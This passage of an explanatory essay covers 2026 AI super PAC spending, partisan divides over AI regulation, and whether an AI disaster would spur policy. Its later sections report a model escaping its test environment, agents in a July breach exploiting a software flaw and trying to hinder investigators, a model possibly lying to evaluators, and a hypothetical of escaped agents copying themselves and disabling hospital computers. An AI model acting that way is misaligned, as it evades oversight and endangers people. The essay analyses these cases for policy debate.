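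The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost even though Public First spent about $15 million to help him, compared with the roughly $8 million Leading the Future spent to defeat him. Leading the Future lost support over the fight, as OpenAI employees protested and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In the general election the network largely stayed out of close races, which had received only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs by late October (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), relaying an analysis by The Intercept). One exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, lost after Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on her.

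Both networks backed candidates from both parties. Leading the Future has a separate arm for each party, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and Public First also has an affiliate for Republicans. This resembles the NRA before 2010 more than the NRA today. But several Republicans backed by Public First lost, so its allies in the new Congress will be mostly Democrats despite its efforts to avoid this. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, but he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

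### Signs to watch in the new Congress

The gap in the polls, Trump's hostility to regulation and the way the midterms distributed supporters of regulation suggest that AI is dividing along party lines. However, most Republican voters want more regulation, the main bills have had sponsors from both parties, and both networks still spend on both sides. The evidence against a party divide is stronger for now, but gun politics also had many cross-party exceptions in the early 1990s.

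Recorded votes may change this. House Democrats can now pass an AI bill without any Republican votes, much as they passed background checks in 2019 with eight. If they do, nearly every House Republican will have a "no" vote to defend, and the bill will probably fail in the Senate, where Democrats are four votes short of cloture. A bill written to attract Republican senators would be weaker, but voters would have no party line to follow. Whether Jay Obernolte signs on to Trahan's new draft will be an early sign of which approach she is taking.

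Investigations could also push the parties apart. Lau and colleagues report that incoming chairs have promised to look into AI companies, chip sales and the White House's ties to the industry. These are legitimate subjects, but hearings about Trump would give Republicans a reason to defend the companies. The parties may stay closer on chip exports. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both said in November that they supported adding limits on sales to China to the annual defence bill. If that agreement survives the change of majority, at least one part of AI policy will remain outside the party fight.

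How Republicans explain their defeat also matters. Before the election, Swarztrauber said that a wave large enough to flip the Senate could push the party towards tougher bills such as Hawley's. The wave came, so he may be right, though Republicans can also blame prices or Trump. The next round of polls should help show whether Republican voters are changing their views. If the share of Republicans who say the government does too little falls from 54 percent to well under half, while the share of Democrats stays near 80 percent, Trump's cues are probably starting to influence them.

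## Whether an AI disaster would be different

The AI incidents of 2026 killed nobody, and Congress had passed no law in response by early December. Many people who worry about AI expect a worse incident to lead to new laws. They call this a warning shot, a harm or near miss, short of catastrophe, that shows people a larger danger. Others, including some who want much stricter rules, think governments would probably fail to act on one. Both sides argue mostly by analogy, because there has not yet been a large AI disaster.

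### Reasons to expect a stronger response

People who doubt that an AI disaster would lead to strong regulation often cite COVID-19, which killed millions of people without leading to serious preparation for the next pandemic. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger lc replies that most people see a pandemic as a natural event, whereas they could blame an AI disaster on an industry. lc gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The accident has not been conclusively linked to any deaths, but lc says the regulation that followed made new American reactors too expensive to build.

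The example is weaker than it looks because the accident was only one cause of the decline. American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast. Banks and BP were also easy to blame, yet Congress later loosened the banking law and never passed the drilling bill.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks governments may act before a disaster happens, because AI threatens politicians themselves. Politicians' own lives were not clearly at stake in earlier disasters, so they could usually wait. If they came to believe that a single AI incident could kill everyone, he expects they would treat the risk like that of a war with a rival power. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

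But governments that understood nuclear weapons mostly responded by building them. The United States and the Soviet Union both said after 1945 that they wanted disarmament, but they could not agree on terms, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was not signed until 1968. A politician who fears that China will have dangerous AI first may likewise want American companies to go faster. The argument also holds only if politicians believe in the danger, which President Trump calls a hoax.

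Rules are also easier to enforce when they cover only a few companies. A reply to lc's post points out that bans on strong encryption have had little effect because anyone can run the software. Building a reactor takes specialised equipment and a lot of money, so regulators can control nearly everyone who tries. Frontier AI is currently closer to reactors, since only a handful of companies can afford to build it, while a gun law has to reach tens of millions of owners. But a few companies with a lot at stake can easily organise against a law, as the banks did. Enforcement will also become harder if models that anyone can download catch up with frontier models.

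Some AI companies say they want rules. In CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*, Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, says no industry has ever asked Congress to regulate it before. That is an exaggeration, since Mark Zuckerberg asked for new internet rules in 2019. But Fitzpatrick's explanation, that no company wants to be careful alone, makes sense.

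AI companies that ask for rules may not accept strict ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes, citing Politico, a draft bill that Anthropic has been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. An outside evaluator, whom the company could pay, would report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to convince a federal judge to block the model. No other agency could stop a release. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that paying the evaluators creates a conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act has about the same threshold but would let the Commerce secretary act without going to a judge first.

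Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed a controlled slowdown of AI development in September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* calls the proposal unrealistic and suspects that its main purpose is political control of AI. The proposal had little immediate effect. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that month that Trump and Congress were "not rushing to act".

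### Why people may learn little from a disaster

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a disaster changes the minds only of people who already have an explanation for it. In her example, an AI system that runs intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. The release of ChatGPT did no visible harm, but Elmore took it as a warning and changed careers within months, because she already had firm views about what it would mean if a machine could hold a conversation.

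The record of 2026 partly supports her. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay written in August, lists earlier incidents that drew little response:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims.
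- In April Anthropic disclosed, deep in a 244-page document, that a model had escaped its test environment and posted on public web pages.

After the Hugging Face breach in July, by contrast, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. The Mexican attack probably hurt far more people, so the size of the harm cannot explain the difference. The essay suggests that officials paid attention because the AI companies stressed that the July incidents mattered. That is plausible, but it may also have mattered that OpenAI's agents had found and used a previously unknown software flaw, and that the victims in Mexico were not American voters.

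People who followed the July breach closely still disagreed about what it meant. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to the technology newsletter Platformer. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that OpenAI turned the crisis into a display of how powerful its models were. The writer Gwern Branwen has argued more generally that calling something a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation. A near miss does little damage, so a sceptic can always call it a minor fault that the company has fixed.

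Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first. They conclude that any disaster people survive will come from a weaker system, and that companies can then say a smarter one would have prevented it. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a bioweapon, for example, a company could say that the model had been too dumb to notice.

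They also doubt that societies respond well to shocks. Before COVID-19, some experts had warned about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few researchers do this work, so a ban would have affected few people, and scientists still dispute whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic. Yet the research was still largely unrestricted worldwide in 2025, although the United States was moving to stop funding it. This is a weak test of how people would respond to a disaster with a known cause, because a laboratory leak has not been proved.

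A warning could also come too late. Rob Bensinger, who argued with lc in the replies to the post, wrote that a warning might come six weeks before a catastrophe instead of six years. He added that it would at best change how afraid people are, and that they would not learn from it what to do.

Forecasting research led by Philip Tetlock suggests that if AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage, some sceptics would raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1 to only 0.25 percent. Some of them may have assumed that governments would respond with strict rules, which would make a later catastrophe less likely.

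### What a warning shot would have to satisfy

In 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development published a framework for judging possible warning shots. It has eight conditions:

1. The event is likely to happen.
2. It comes early enough for governments to respond.
3. It is visceral, so that people feel its effects.
4. It happens suddenly, before people can get used to it.
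5. It surprises them.
6. They attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly.
7. It produces a backlash against AI development, not enthusiasm for more AI.
8. A workable policy and people to advocate it are ready.

The researchers graded pandemics, several military uses of AI, and attacks on infrastructure against the first seven conditions. They concluded that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

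The researchers want AI development to stop, so their backlash condition is stricter than necessary for people who want only audits or liability rules. The framework is also too lenient in one way, because an event can meet every condition and still not win over 60 senators. The Sandy Hook shooting was sudden and horrifying, nobody doubted who was responsible, and senators had a bill ready within months, but the bill failed.

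### Which shocks led to international agreements

A separate historical review examined when shocks lead to agreements between countries. Its author chose well-documented cases with different outcomes that people often mention in debates about AI, then looked for what the successes had in common.

| Shock | Agreement | The review's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty | The harm stayed in one country, whose own regulator could respond |
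| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout crossed borders, its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could draft treaties quickly |
| Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A UN body had prepared the ground, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, with no direct enforcement and without the United States | Countries put themselves first and disputed the virus's origin |

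The review concludes that an agreement is more likely if the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and both a suitable international body and a solution already exist. Smaller shocks can help create these conditions. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance, and operators worldwide copied the model after Chernobyl.

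There are too few cases to test five conditions, and the author calls the result only a rough map. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was obvious, and the same agency was there to organise a response, but it led only to a non-binding plan. The Chernobyl conventions required countries to warn and help each other after an accident, but did not require them to make their reactors safer.

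Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, is more hopeful, arguing that lasting international regimes more often come from systemic failure than from foresight. It cites Chernobyl and the Basel III bank rules. But American regulators proposed loosening their version of the bank rules in 2026. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the two countries leading its development are rivals.

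### Three hypothetical disasters

Criminals might use a commercial model to cut fuel and electricity supplies in several states for a week. Terrorists might use one to help engineer a virus that kills millions. Or a company's own agents might escape from a test, copy themselves to rented servers and disable hospital computers before anyone can stop them. The framework covers events like the first two, but it only lists an escaped AI without grading it, so the entries in the last column are more speculative.

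| Condition | Cyberattack | Engineered outbreak | Escaped agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | Plausible | Small versions have happened |
| Early enough | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes | Yes, if patients die |
| Sudden | Doubtful after many smaller attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Surprising | Doubtful | Yes | Less so after 2026 |
| Attributed to AI | Probably | Doubtful | Yes, if records survive |
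| Backlash | Weak | Weak | Probably strong |
| Policy ready | Partly | Partly | Yes, in pending bills |

A major AI-assisted cyberattack would be easy to notice. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, and the company stopped pumping fuel, which led to panic buying and shortages in the southeastern United States. Within weeks the government ordered pipeline companies to report attacks, and in 2022 Congress passed a broader reporting law. Both rules applied to companies that hackers might attack. After an AI-assisted attack, Congress might again regulate the victims, and AI companies would say that defenders need better models. If a hostile government was behind the attack, most of the anger would be directed at that government.

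The outbreak would be the most harmful of the three but the hardest to trace to AI. Investigators would have to show that someone had engineered the virus, find out who, and establish that a model had given important help. If they had an even chance at each step, they would complete all three only one time in eight. The developer might have deleted the conversations or might want to hide them, and a careful terrorist would use a model that runs on a private computer. Governments would also be busy with the emergency, and many people would want AI to help find a vaccine. But if police arrested somebody whose chat records showed step-by-step help, the public would have a company to blame for mass death, and lc's prediction looks most convincing in that case.

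In the case of the escaped agents, no criminal would share the blame with the developer. The July breach resembled this case on a small scale. It was sudden and OpenAI admitted responsibility, but few people felt any effects. People would notice a larger escape but might struggle to reconstruct it. Platformer reports that some agents in July made attempts, mostly unsuccessful, that could keep people from working out what happened if similar attempts succeeded in future. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to help analyse the records and could not rule out that the model had lied.

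The main weakness of the third case is timing. If people can still stop the agents, the company may describe the incident as a fault it has repaired, as Anthropic did when it blamed badly configured tests. A new law may not help if people can no longer stop the agents.

### A strong response to the wrong problem

Governments can also overreact or act against the wrong target. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by invading Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. They think politicians might use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, a ban that Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome. But officials with other plans could also use the disaster, for example to put a military agency in charge of building more powerful AI.

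Bensinger worries that the strictest rules would apply where developers are already most careful, and that the least careful would gain ground as a result. Another reply to lc's post warns that Congress could accidentally outlaw useful safety research. For example, a hastily written ban on dangerous behaviour might also cover the tests that provoke it.

The right response to an AI disaster depends on its cause. The Kill Switch Act would not stop a terrorist who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Screening of synthetic DNA orders might stop that terrorist, and could be a better response to an engineered outbreak than any limit on AI, but it would do nothing about AI agents that escape from a test. For loss of control, the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection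 for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and stronger safety practices at developers.

Several authors want governments to decide more in advance. Chatham House suggests draft commitments that countries could adopt quickly in a crisis. Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect coordination after prevention fails. He proposes that companies and governments tell each other beforehand what they would do in particular situations and how they would decide. Advocates could also ask sceptical politicians now what event would change their minds. That would make it harder to dismiss such an event later as a fault that has been fixed.
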